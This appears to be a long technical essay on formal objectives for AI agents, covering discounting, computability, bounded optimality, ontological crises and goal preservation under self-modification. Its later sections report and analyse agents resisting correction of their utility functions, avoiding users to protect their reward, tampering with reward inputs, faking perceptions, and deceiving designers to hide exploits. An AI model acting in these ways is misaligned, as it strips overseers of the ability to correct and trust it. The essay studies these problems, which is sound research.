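An agent could settle for nearly optimal choices. This avoids one problem, that ties are hard to detect. At γ = 0.9, for example, jobs A and B are both worth exactly 10 if B pays 100/9. An agent that adds up A's wages one at a time can put ever tighter limits on A's value, but it will never find a difference between the jobs or prove that there is none. If it is willing to lose up to some small amount ε, it can stop early and take either job.

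Discounting also helps, because an agent that knows its environment can ignore everything beyond a certain horizon, even if the environment never ends. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 51 steps make up less than 0.5% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99 this takes 528 steps. Leike and Hutter use this to show that near-optimal choices are computable for such an agent. Computing them may still be far from practical, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with the horizon.

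For AIXI, which doesn't know its environment, the best result is weaker. Near-optimal choices are "limit computable", meaning that a program can give a provisional answer and keep revising it until it stops changing, but nobody can tell when the answer is final.

Even this result depends on how the objective is written. The older formula for an AIXI that lives for ever counts only the rewards in futures that never end, so it doesn't maximise expected discounted reward, although it appears to. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the world continues with no further rewards. The older formula favours the second action. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive formula that does maximise expected discounted reward, because it counts every reward the agent receives. Their result for near-optimal choices applies to the recursive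 formula.

A single small decision problem with hidden states (a POMDP) can cause trouble similar to AIXI's, even though AIXI considers an enormous range of environments. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and threshold, whether some policy has an expected total reward above the threshold when the agent acts for ever. This holds with or without discounting. The proof builds on an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine succeed with more than a given probability, and a plan that an agent follows without using observations is much like such a string.

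With discounting, however, an agent can still use value iteration to approximate the value as closely as it wants, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. If the agent instead wants to maximise its chance of ever reaching some target, without discounting, no algorithm can in general reliably tell whether the best possible chance is above 2/3 or below 1/3. Fijalkow and colleagues found an exception for POMDPs in which the agent, once it knows the hidden state, will always know it afterwards.

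In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) cover a harder version, in which an adversary chooses some of the probabilities. They note that a program can confirm that a discounted value exceeds a threshold whenever it does, but no program can decide the question in every case. The difficult case is when the value exactly equals the threshold, as with the two jobs worth 10, because better approximations then never settle the question.

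| Problem | Exact comparison with a threshold | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Visible states, discounted reward | Computable | Computable |
| Hidden states, discounted reward | Not computable in general | Computable |
| Hidden states, chance of ever reaching a target | Not computable in general | Not computable in general, even to within 1/3 |
| AIXI, recursive formula | Not computable | Computable only in the limit |

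An agent in a known environment rarely needs to know whether two actions are exactly equal in value, so undecidability is a weak objection to giving it a discounted objective. The computation needed for a good approximation is a much stronger objection.

### Expected values that don't exist

An expected utility can be computed only if it exists. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment a probability above zero and whose utility depends on its infinite sequence of perceptions. He proves that if a program can find, for any level of utility, perceptions that guarantee at least that much, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

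Suppose an agent has a series of hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, under which it would receive utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. If every available action leaves such a series possible, the agent has no finite expected utilities to compare.

De Blanc's proof shows that giving strange hypotheses much smaller probabilities does not avoid this if the agent's probabilities have a computable lower bound. Short programs can produce numbers that grow faster than any computable function of the programs' length, so some environments offer more utility than their small probabilities can offset. Infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility.

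Bounded utility solves the problem, since an average of numbers between 0 and 10 is also between 0 and 10. The discounted sum is bounded if the rewards are. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no history is worth more than 10. Discounting alone isn't enough, because a reward that doubles at every step outgrows a discount factor of 0.9. Bounding utility also changes the agent's preferences, because further gains must count for less and less as utility approaches the limit.

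A bound doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy, though. Wyeth and Hutter imagine an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Without discounting, pressing at step 100 gives 0.99 and pressing at step 101 gives slightly more, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, there is a best policy, which is to press at step 4.

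Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that the distant future can make only a small difference to utility once the agent has seen enough of a history. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition, so the discount factor helps to ensure that a best policy exists, as well as expressing the agent's impatience.

### The best program for a machine

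*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, starts from the fact that a designer has to choose a program that runs on a real computer. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every moment, without needing time to think. No chess computer can do that, because a program that searched every line of play would take perhaps 10^50 times too long to find the right move.

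They therefore maximise over programs instead of actions:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that can run on it, and E is a set of environments with their probabilities. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest V of any program in L_M, even if it plays chess badly.

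The utility function is part of V, which the designer uses to rank programs. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent and say that an explicit representation of it inside the agent is "by no means required".

Their example of three decision rules for a machine, such as a mail sorter, shows why. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds to give a recommendation worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds to give one worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds to give one worth 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and a recommendation made after the letter arrives is worth nothing.

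| Program | Chance of finishing in time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 only | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The machine can also run several rules in turn and use the best recommendation it has when time runs out, but no sequence is worth more than 0.25. The program that only runs rule 2 is therefore bounded-optimal. It contains no utilities or arrival times and makes no comparisons, because the designer has already made them, much as Sondik did for his machine.

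Now suppose the deadline is either 6 or 8 seconds, equally often, and the machine can detect which. Always running rule 2 is worth 0.5. A program that stored the three rules' utilities and running times could calculate that rule 3 is better when there are 8 seconds. If this calculation takes 1 second, the program is worth 0.6. If it takes 2 seconds, rule 2 can no longer finish within 6 seconds, nor rule 3 within 8, and the program is worth only 0.35.

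The designer could also write "run rule 2 if the deadline is 6 and rule 3 if it is 8", which is worth 0.6 with almost no delay. Consulting an objective is therefore most useful when there are more situations than the designer can foresee or the machine can store, and the agent can consult the objective fast enough. A letter-sorting machine may never meet those conditions, but a robot that runs a household probably would.

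Bounded optimality moves much of the hard computation to the designer, who has to find the best program for the machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian are "not yet ready to announce" which one plays the best chess. They suggest looking for a program that would match the best one if it ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

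This looser standard allows a single program to handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. In the example with three rules, it does at least as well at every moment as a program designed for the uncertain deadline, provided its machine is four times as fast. But if there is no deadline and each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, the program has no rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it a target for the quality of its answer, which is the only number it needs from the utility function.

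### Deciding what to compute

A bounded-optimal program may think for a fixed time that its designer chose. An agent that represents its objective can instead use it to decide whether thinking is worthwhile. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that rational agents should maximise expected utility, taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

For example, an agent can take job A, worth 10, or job B, whose contract is so complicated that the agent initially thinks B is equally likely to be worth 15 or 5. Before it works through the contract, both jobs have an expected value of 10. If it works through the contract, it can take B when B is worth 15 and A otherwise, for an average of 12.5. Both offers will stay open, but the agent earns nothing while it reads. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the 12.5 falls to 11.25 if reading takes one step and to 10.13 if it takes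 two, so reading is still worthwhile. If reading takes three steps, the value falls to 9.11, so the agent should choose a job without reading the contract.

A program with the fixed rule "never read for more than two steps" would behave the same way. But if γ rises to 0.95 while the jobs keep their values, the agent that calculates the cost of delay from γ will read for up to four steps, while the program will still stop after two.

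Calculating whether to think also takes time, and the agent could ask whether that calculation is worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian point out that this higher-level problem is often harder than the original, so solving it in full is rarely useful. Practical systems approximate it, for instance with rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead. At some level the agent has to run a procedure without first working out whether it should, for much the same reason that Achilles can't write down every rule he uses.

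### Preferences about events

All of this assumes a utility function that scores complete histories. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in his 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent doesn't need one. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which an agent has beliefs about complete possible worlds and gets its preferences from a computable function that assigns each world a number.

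One of his examples is an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. The utility is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. No program can compute this function by reading a history from the beginning, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone might still press it later. But the preference is easy to understand, and the agent can judge how likely the button is to be pressed.

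Demski prefers the approach that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Their agent gives probabilities and values to events, such as "someone presses the button", without having to build them out of complete worlds. For two events X and Y that can't both happen, the values have to satisfy

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent values taking job B at 10.26. It might later divide this event into two, one in which the employer pays, with a probability of 0.95 and a value of 10.8, and one in which the employer defaults, with a probability of 0.05 and a value of 0. The weighted average is 10.26, so the agent's values are consistent. If they weren't, it would have to revise at least one of these numbers. The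 agent could divide "the employer pays" into smaller events, but it never has to reach a complete description of the world.

An agent of this kind needs a computable way to revise its values as it learns and thinks, but not a computable function on worlds. That seems an improvement for any agent that has to reason about a universe much larger than itself.

The approach changes the form of a stated objective, but it doesn't make one unnecessary. The averaging rule only keeps values consistent with one another. An agent that hated being paid could satisfy it just as well as one that loved it. To have the discounted objective, an agent also needs something like

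value of working in job A from now on = 1 + 0.9 × value of working in job A from the next step on

If the two values are the same, as they should be for a job that never changes, the only solution is 10. An agent could store this equation and reason from it without summing an infinite series. The objective is then a condition linking the values of events, and it still includes γ. The agent also still needs a procedure for choosing the action with the highest value.

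The approach also does not guarantee sensible behaviour. An agent that wants the button pressed may always expect to press it later, and so never press it. Wyeth and Hutter's agent has this problem whether it values histories or events, unless discounting or something else gives it a reason not to wait.

### When the terms stop referring

A learning agent may replace its model of the world, and its objective may use terms from the old model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, because its goal may be undefined in the new model.

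He proposes carrying the utility function over to the new model by finding a translation between the two models' states that makes them respond as similarly as possible to the same actions. The translation can involve probabilities, so a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

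In a simplified version, a delivery robot believes that a corridor has two places, "left" and "right". It can move left, move right or wait, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the right, where the customers are. It then discovers that the corridor has three places in a row, 1, 2 and 3, none of which appears in its old objective.

The robot can test a translation by calculating the result of each action from each place in two ways. It can translate its position into the old model and then make the move there, or make the move in the new model and then translate the result. A good translation gives nearly the same answer both ways. Places 1 and 3 are easy to translate. Moving left from place 1 leaves the robot where it is, as it does at the left end of the old model, so place 1 matches that end. Place 3 matches the right end in the same way.

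Place 2 is harder to translate. Let p be the probability that it translates as "right". If the robot moves right from place 1, it ends up at the right in the old model and in place 2 in the new one, so p should be 1. If it moves left from place 3, it ends up at the left in the old model and again in place 2 in the new one, so p should be 0. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another, gives a total mismatch of −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 1/2.

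| New place | Translation | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 |
| 2 | Half left, half right | 0.5 |
| 3 | Right | 1 |

The robot can plan again, but it may not do what its designer wanted. Suppose customers wait only in place 3, and the floor is bad, so a robot that leaves place 2 reaches place 3 with probability q and otherwise breaks down for good. At γ = 0.9, staying in place 2 for ever is worth 5, and moving on is worth 0.5 + 9q. The robot will therefore stay in place 2 whenever q is below 1/2, collecting a reward there even though it has no customers to serve. If the reward in place 2 were 0, it would always move on.

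Symmetry causes a worse problem. If both models represent a corridor as two places, one at each end, the only action may be "go to the other end", and the robot's sensors may be unable to tell the ends apart. Matching each place with its old counterpart then reproduces the old behaviour perfectly, but so does matching each with the opposite end. A method that compares only behaviour can't identify which translation sends the robot to its customers.

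These cases suggest that the old model doesn't always contain enough information to determine what the objective means in the new one. The designer may never have decided whether halfway counts. An agent with preferences about events could keep the event "a customer receives a parcel" when it changes its map, which would avoid the problem with place 2. But it would still need to know how the new model's states relate to that event.

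### Pointing into a learned model

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define utility by what the agent perceives. AIXI's rewards arrive through its input, so they keep their meaning however much its beliefs about the world change. The drawback, according to De Blanc's paper on convergence, is that this is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

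An agent with such an objective may prefer to fake its perceptions. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations, and argued that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) tries to prevent this by defining utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model.

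The designer doesn't know in advance what model the agent will learn, so the written objective has to contain descriptions that the agent can match to parts of that model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. A name, an address and some photographs could help the agent find John Smith in its model.

He works through a much smaller case. An environment has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent can see s and v, but it also has a delusion box that lets it replace what it sees with anything it likes. It receives a utility of 1 whenever one of its outputs, a, equals "the environment variable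 that is not observed".

During a training period, the agent learns that two variables can't explain the repeating pattern of seven observations, so there must be a third. The description matches that third variable, r. While the agent watches the environment, it can set a correctly every time, because r always equals the last value of s. If it used the delusion box, it would no longer know s for certain. Its accuracy would fall to 99% at the next step and eventually drift towards 50%. The agent leaves the box alone because it needs accurate observations to get utility.

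Hibbard admits that he argues from examples and hasn't proved the result for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing the environment also depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. If it were fully deterministic, an agent with a perfect model could calculate r forever without observing anything, so it would lose nothing by using the delusion box.

The descriptions can fail as well. If the model had no unobserved variable, or had two, the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" wouldn't identify a single variable. Hibbard says that the agent would either fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He replies that designers know a good deal about the physical world and couldn't write a sensible objective without any such knowledge. This reply is fair for John Smith, because any adequate model of his town should include him. It is less convincing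 for "healthy", which a more detailed model of the body might divide into hundreds of measurements that don't always agree.

Much of the objective's content therefore lies in the matching procedure. Two agents could store the same sentence about John Smith's health and pursue different things if one judges his health by his temperature and the other by how far he can walk. An agent that could read only the sentence wouldn't know which it was pursuing.

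In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that errors in the agent's model cause errors in its utility function. He recommends that the agent recompute both as it gains experience and computing power. But the agent chooses its actions using its current, inaccurate utility function, and it might calculate that preventing the updates would score higher by that function.

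## Whether a self-modifying agent has reason to write its objective down

An agent that can edit its own program can also change, erase or accidentally lose its objective. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this danger gives any sufficiently capable agent a reason to write its objective down. If he is right, an agent could end up with a written objective even if its designers didn't include one.

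### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that a system able to improve itself will tend to work out what its goals are and express them as a utility function. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. A better algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, so a capable agent will want to rewrite itself.
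2. A rewrite that subtly changed its goals would do damage for just as long, judged by the goals it has now.
3. Its designers may have buried those goals in a complicated algorithm, where a later edit could easily destroy them.
4. The agent therefore has reason to work out what its goals are and record them for its future versions.
5. The record should be a utility function, because conflicting goals have to be weighed against one another and inconsistent preferences waste resources.

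Omohundro illustrates the waste that circular preferences can cause with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles forever. He illustrates the danger of a changed goal with a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books.

A circuit that multiplies a steady wage by 10 and a payment due at the next step by 0.9 illustrates the third step. Suppose an agent built around this circuit wants to handle payments due in two steps. The right multiplier is 0.81, but nothing in the circuit shows that 0.9 was a discount for one step of delay. The agent might reuse 0.9, and it would then make some choices that are worse by its original objective.

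The fourth step doesn't always follow, because an agent can preserve a component it doesn't understand by leaving it alone. If it only wants faster memory, it can copy the component unchanged. It needs to know the component's purpose if it wants to extend or replace it. Omohundro has these larger changes in mind in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he says that autonomous systems will want to redesign themselves completely, which requires a precise model of their present design and especially of their utility functions.

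### Where the motive would come from

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, asks why a program with no explicit goal would start working out what its goals are. If researchers assembled an AI from tricks that happened to produce intelligent decisions, an observer could describe it as pursuing goals, but it would have no particular reason to stabilise them. The poster suspects that the argument that it would do so attributes a human habit to machines, since people have a word for goals and like to wonder what their own are.

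One commenter replied that a planning agent needs a model of the world, which will include the agent because it is part of its own surroundings. The simplest model of the agent will probably include its goals. This explains how an agent could come to describe its goals without any special motive to look for them. But the description would be an ascribed objective, which the agent attributes to itself as an observer would. An agent could predict that it will behave as if γ were 0.9 without treating 0.9 as a standard that its successors ought to meet.

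Another commenter defined an agent as something whose actions steer the future towards certain goals. A successor is part of that future, so an agent that built successors with different goals wouldn't be steering towards its own. A critic replied that we can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. The commenter agreed that a successor can likewise share its predecessor's goals even if nobody has specified them explicitly. This seems right, but Omohundro doesn't distinguish the claim that an agent will preserve its goals from the claim that it will write them down.

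A third dispute was about chess programs, which Omohundro likes to use as examples. They play better than any human and have a simple goal, but they never try to acquire resources or protect themselves, and more computing power wouldn't make them start. Omohundro's defenders replied that these programs are narrow and can't represent anything beyond the board. Both sides are right. A program has reason to protect its goal only if edits to itself are among the options it compares and it compares them by their consequences. A look-ahead planner with a model of its own program meets both conditions, while a policy network that maps observations directly to actions meets neither, however well it performs. The poster eventually concluded that a self-improving AI assembled from tricks needn't ever make its values permanent, and that it could be just as dangerous.

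The suspicion about human habits is less persuasive for systems built on language models, which have the word "goal" and were trained on plenty of text about goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* considers such an agent that thinks at length during complicated tasks, and suggests that it may also reason about its top-level goals. That would produce a written goal, though it could differ from whatever the network's weights carry out.

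Even an agent with a good motive for writing its objective down might not find a unique objective to write. The Q-table with entries of 10 for job A and 10.8 for job B fits a γ of 0.9 with rewards of 1 per step for job A and 12 for job B. It also fits a γ of 0.95 with rewards of 0.5 per step and 11.37. Suppose someone offers twice job B's reward, ten steps from now. Under the first objective, the offer is worth 24 × 0.9^10 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so an agent that had written that objective down would stay with job A. Under the second, it is worth 22.74 × 0.95^10 = 13.6, so the agent would accept. The agent would therefore settle questions that its old program left open, and it could settle them differently from its designers.

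### Three ways to judge a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument for preserving goals. At every step t, the agent in their model chooses an ordinary action and the utility function u_(t+1) that it will use from the next step. It can keep its current function, u_t, or install any other. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts them by γ.

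They compare three formulas for the value of a choice. Here h′ is the history after the choice and the observation that follows, π is the agent's current policy, and π_(t+1) is the policy it will have after the change.

- Hedonistic: E[ u_(t+1)(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]
- Ignorant: E[ u_t(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]
- Realistic: E[ u_t(h′) + γ V^(π_(t+1))(h′) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its current function, but predicts its behaviour as if modifying itself could not change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts that modifying itself will change how it acts.

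Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent has two games left to play, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and has a γ of 0.9. It wins with probability 0.8 if it plays carefully and 0.1 if it plays at random. It can submit the command that replaces its utility function during the first game, which it will play carefully either way. Afterwards every move would seem equally good to it, so assume it would play the second game at random.

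| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of swapping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Swap |
| Ignorant | 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.89 | Keep |

By the original utility function, swapping is worth 0.89. The ignorant agent might do it anyway because it expects to go on playing carefully.

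These formulas show that the instruction "maximise your expected discounted future utility" is ambiguous. "Your future utility" could mean the future as scored by the agent's present utility function, or the scores that its future functions will give. The two readings coincide for an agent that can't change its utility function, so the ordinary formula doesn't need to distinguish them. An agent that can change its function and reads the instruction the second way will swap it for one that gives higher scores. A designer who states the objective to a self-modifying agent therefore has to specify which utility function to use.

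### What the theorems protect

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by always installing the function that returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function.

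The "only if" depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that utility functions ignore modifications. A designer could stop an ignorant agent from modifying itself by making its utility function penalise every modification. Everitt and colleagues avoid such a penalty because it would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code.

Hibbard proved that a self-modifying agent would change neither its utility function nor its discount factor, assuming that it modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that assumption. They point out that Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents. They show that a realistic agent does itself no harm, however it breaks ties.

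But their theorem concerns the agent's choices, which don't always require a written utility function. Suppose a realistic agent that sorts mail works out that running the same rule every time is optimal. It could delete its utility function and keep the rule, and this would be harmless by the theorem's standard. Omohundro mentions a similar exception to goal preservation, in which an agent deletes parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use because storing the function takes a lot of resources. Self-modification can therefore give an agent a reason to erase its objective as well as a reason to write it down. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the agent expects to meet situations that its present rules don't cover.

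One of Omohundro's exceptions, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. Suppose a robot's future is worth 10 if thieves leave it alone and 4 if they rob it. If it adds a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and shows the new function to the thieves, they will stay away, and its future will be worth 9.5 by its old function. A realistic agent would make this change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's modifications don't affect its surroundings, and here the thieves respond to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, likewise suggest that an AI might modify its utility function to cooperate and bargain better.

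*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a test for such incentives. The test caps the value of each future in which the goal has changed at what that future would be worth with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it. Capping the robot's 9.5 at 4 removes the advantage of becoming vengeful, so the robot's goal fails the test.

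The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives. A realistic version won't replace that utility function, but it might hack the chess program to send it rewards for games it hasn't won.

Even when the theorem applies, its consequences may be unwelcome, because a realistic agent will resist correction of any mistake the designers made in its original utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a rock-gathering agent that avoids its user so that the user can't change its reward function. An agent that ignores the effects of future changes to its goal has no such reason to avoid the user, but it is also less careful about changes it might make itself.

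### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that abandoning a goal never makes an agent fail to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because the agent hasn't yet failed while it has the goal, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal. In a short defence of the argument, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, one of the authors accepts that preserving a goal is usually useful and denies only that abandoning it is irrational.

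*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. Replying to a different commenter, a co-author suggested that an agent may use its current goal to evaluate the future and still regard failing at that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal.

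For the discounted objective, the critic is right. If a blue wall on the second day has a utility of 1 and γ is 0.9, pressing the button is worth 0.9 today and not pressing it is worth 0, so a maximiser has to press it. The author's suggestion describes an agent with a different objective, under which an unpainted wall would stop counting as a loss once Marian stopped caring about it. People may well have some goals like that. Another participant in the discussion doubted that designers know how to build useful agents with such goals, because the obvious formula adds up the utility of each moment as judged by the agent's goals at that moment, which gives the agent a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy.

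### What small errors cost

Everitt and colleagues assume a perfect maximiser. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider four ways an agent could be slightly imperfect. The agent's choices might fall short of the best by up to ε in expected discounted utility. It might choose perfectly but have a utility function wrong by up to ε at each step, or beliefs that misstate the probability of what it will observe next by up to ε. Or it might use a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ*.

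The loss is measured from step t onwards, without discounting it back to the start. The table gives upper limits on this loss, with examples for γ = 0.9. At that value, the most an agent can gain or lose in total is 10, or 20 when measured with a correct discount factor of 0.95.

| Error | Most the agent can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 0.82 at step 21, all 10 from step 45 |
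| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 1.65 |
| Wrong discount factor | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | γ* = 0.95: 8.5 |

Only the first limit grows with time. Suppose the agent can replace itself with a program that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing for ever. From step 45, the replacement loses everything the agent could still have earned, which is worth 10 at that point. Discounted back to the first step, that loss is 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 might accept the replacement. If the agent couldn't modify itself and never fell short of the best by more than 0.1 in any situation, it would lose at most 0.1 from any step onwards.

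The deterioration doesn't matter by the agent's own discounted standard, as Tětek and colleagues acknowledge, but it does matter to designers who care about the distant future and chose a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable. A lower γ makes the deterioration faster.

The limit on the loss from a wrong discount factor is large but stays the same over time. In the formula, k is the number of steps over which the agent's discounting halves a reward's weight, about 6.6 when γ is 0.9. Suppose one job pays 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and another pays nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step for ever. At γ = 0.9, the jobs are worth 5.22 and 4.78, so the agent takes the short one. At the correct γ of 0.95, they are worth 6.03 and 13.97, so the agent loses 7.93 by its choice. Self-modification doesn't raise the limit, because a perfect maximiser judges every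 replacement by its current γ and won't adopt one that does worse by that standard, which also means it won't correct the error.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. But the limits for wrong beliefs take the size of the error as given, and self-modification might increase it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can overfit if it chooses changes to its own learning process because they score well on limited evidence. It might become a learner too flexible for the amount of data it has.

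Tětek and colleagues also prove that if a later version of the agent still comes within ε of the best achievable value under the original objective, it does at most ε worse from that point than the original policy would. So it would help if every successor had to keep consulting the same objective with the same accuracy. This is a better reason for an imperfect agent to preserve a working objective than the possibility of forgetting it. But the agent may not insist on this requirement, because the harm it prevents is far enough in the future to be worth less than ε today.

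### Hiding the objective from the agent

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes the opposite of Omohundro's explicit utility function. An "oblivious agent" has a hidden utility function, w, inside a black box. The agent can submit a possible state of the world and get a score, but it can't read or change the function. It forgets the score of the state it chooses as soon as it has decided, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is

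w(s) − k

where k is a penalty that grows with how much the agent knows about w. The agent knows about the penalty and tries to keep it small.

Garcia argues that when an agent misbehaves, people will correct it by explaining what it did wrong, and that this will teach it something about w. To avoid the penalty that comes with correction, the agent will try to work out what its designers want and do that. Suppose a state that exploits a flaw in w scores 10 and the state the designers want scores 6. If the designers are certain to correct the exploit, a penalty of 5 reduces its value to 5, and the agent behaves well. A penalty of 3 leaves it at 7, and the agent exploits the flaw. The designers therefore have to set a penalty larger than 4, the gap between the two scores.

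Deception makes this harder. If the agent can hide the exploit with probability p, and the only consequence of failing is the penalty k, the exploit is worth 10 − (1 − p)k. To bring that value below 6, k must exceed 40 when p is 0.9 and 400 when p is 0.99. Garcia says that some penalty is always large enough unless the agent is certain of success. That is true if the designers know p in advance, but any penalty they fix beforehand will fail against an agent that is good enough at deception. This weakens Garcia's claim that the chances of alignment improve as agents become more intelligent, since a better understanding of people also helps an agent to deceive them.

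Garcia also claims that the method works for any hidden function w, even one unrelated to what the designers want. But in that case, the agent would learn about the designers' wishes from a correction and nothing about w, so there would be no penalty to avoid. The method needs corrections to reveal w, which they can do only if w is related to the designers' intentions or the designers choose to disclose it.

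Garcia reports no experiments, because he thought no agent yet understood other minds well enough. He admits that an oblivious agent might find it easiest to change what its designers want, and that it isn't clear how to impose the three restrictions on a language model.

The black box also hides less than it seems to. If w scored histories by discounted reward, the agent could ask for the score of a reward of 1 now and of the same reward one step later. Scores of 1 and 0.9 would reveal that γ is 0.9. Only the penalty discourages the agent from working this out, and applying the penalty requires some way to measure how much the agent knows. The agent can also reason from the fact that its utility is an unknown score minus a penalty for knowledge, so in effect it has a stated objective with one term left blank. Garcia's argument depends on the agent being able to read the rest of that objective.

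## Proofs and predictions about an objective that involves the agent itself

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 will choose at the next step between job A, worth 10, and job B, worth 10.8, and somebody offers it a third job, worth 9.5, that it can only accept now. If it would choose B, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72, so it should decline the offer. If it would choose A, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it should accept. To follow its objective now, the agent has to predict how it will follow the same objective one step later.

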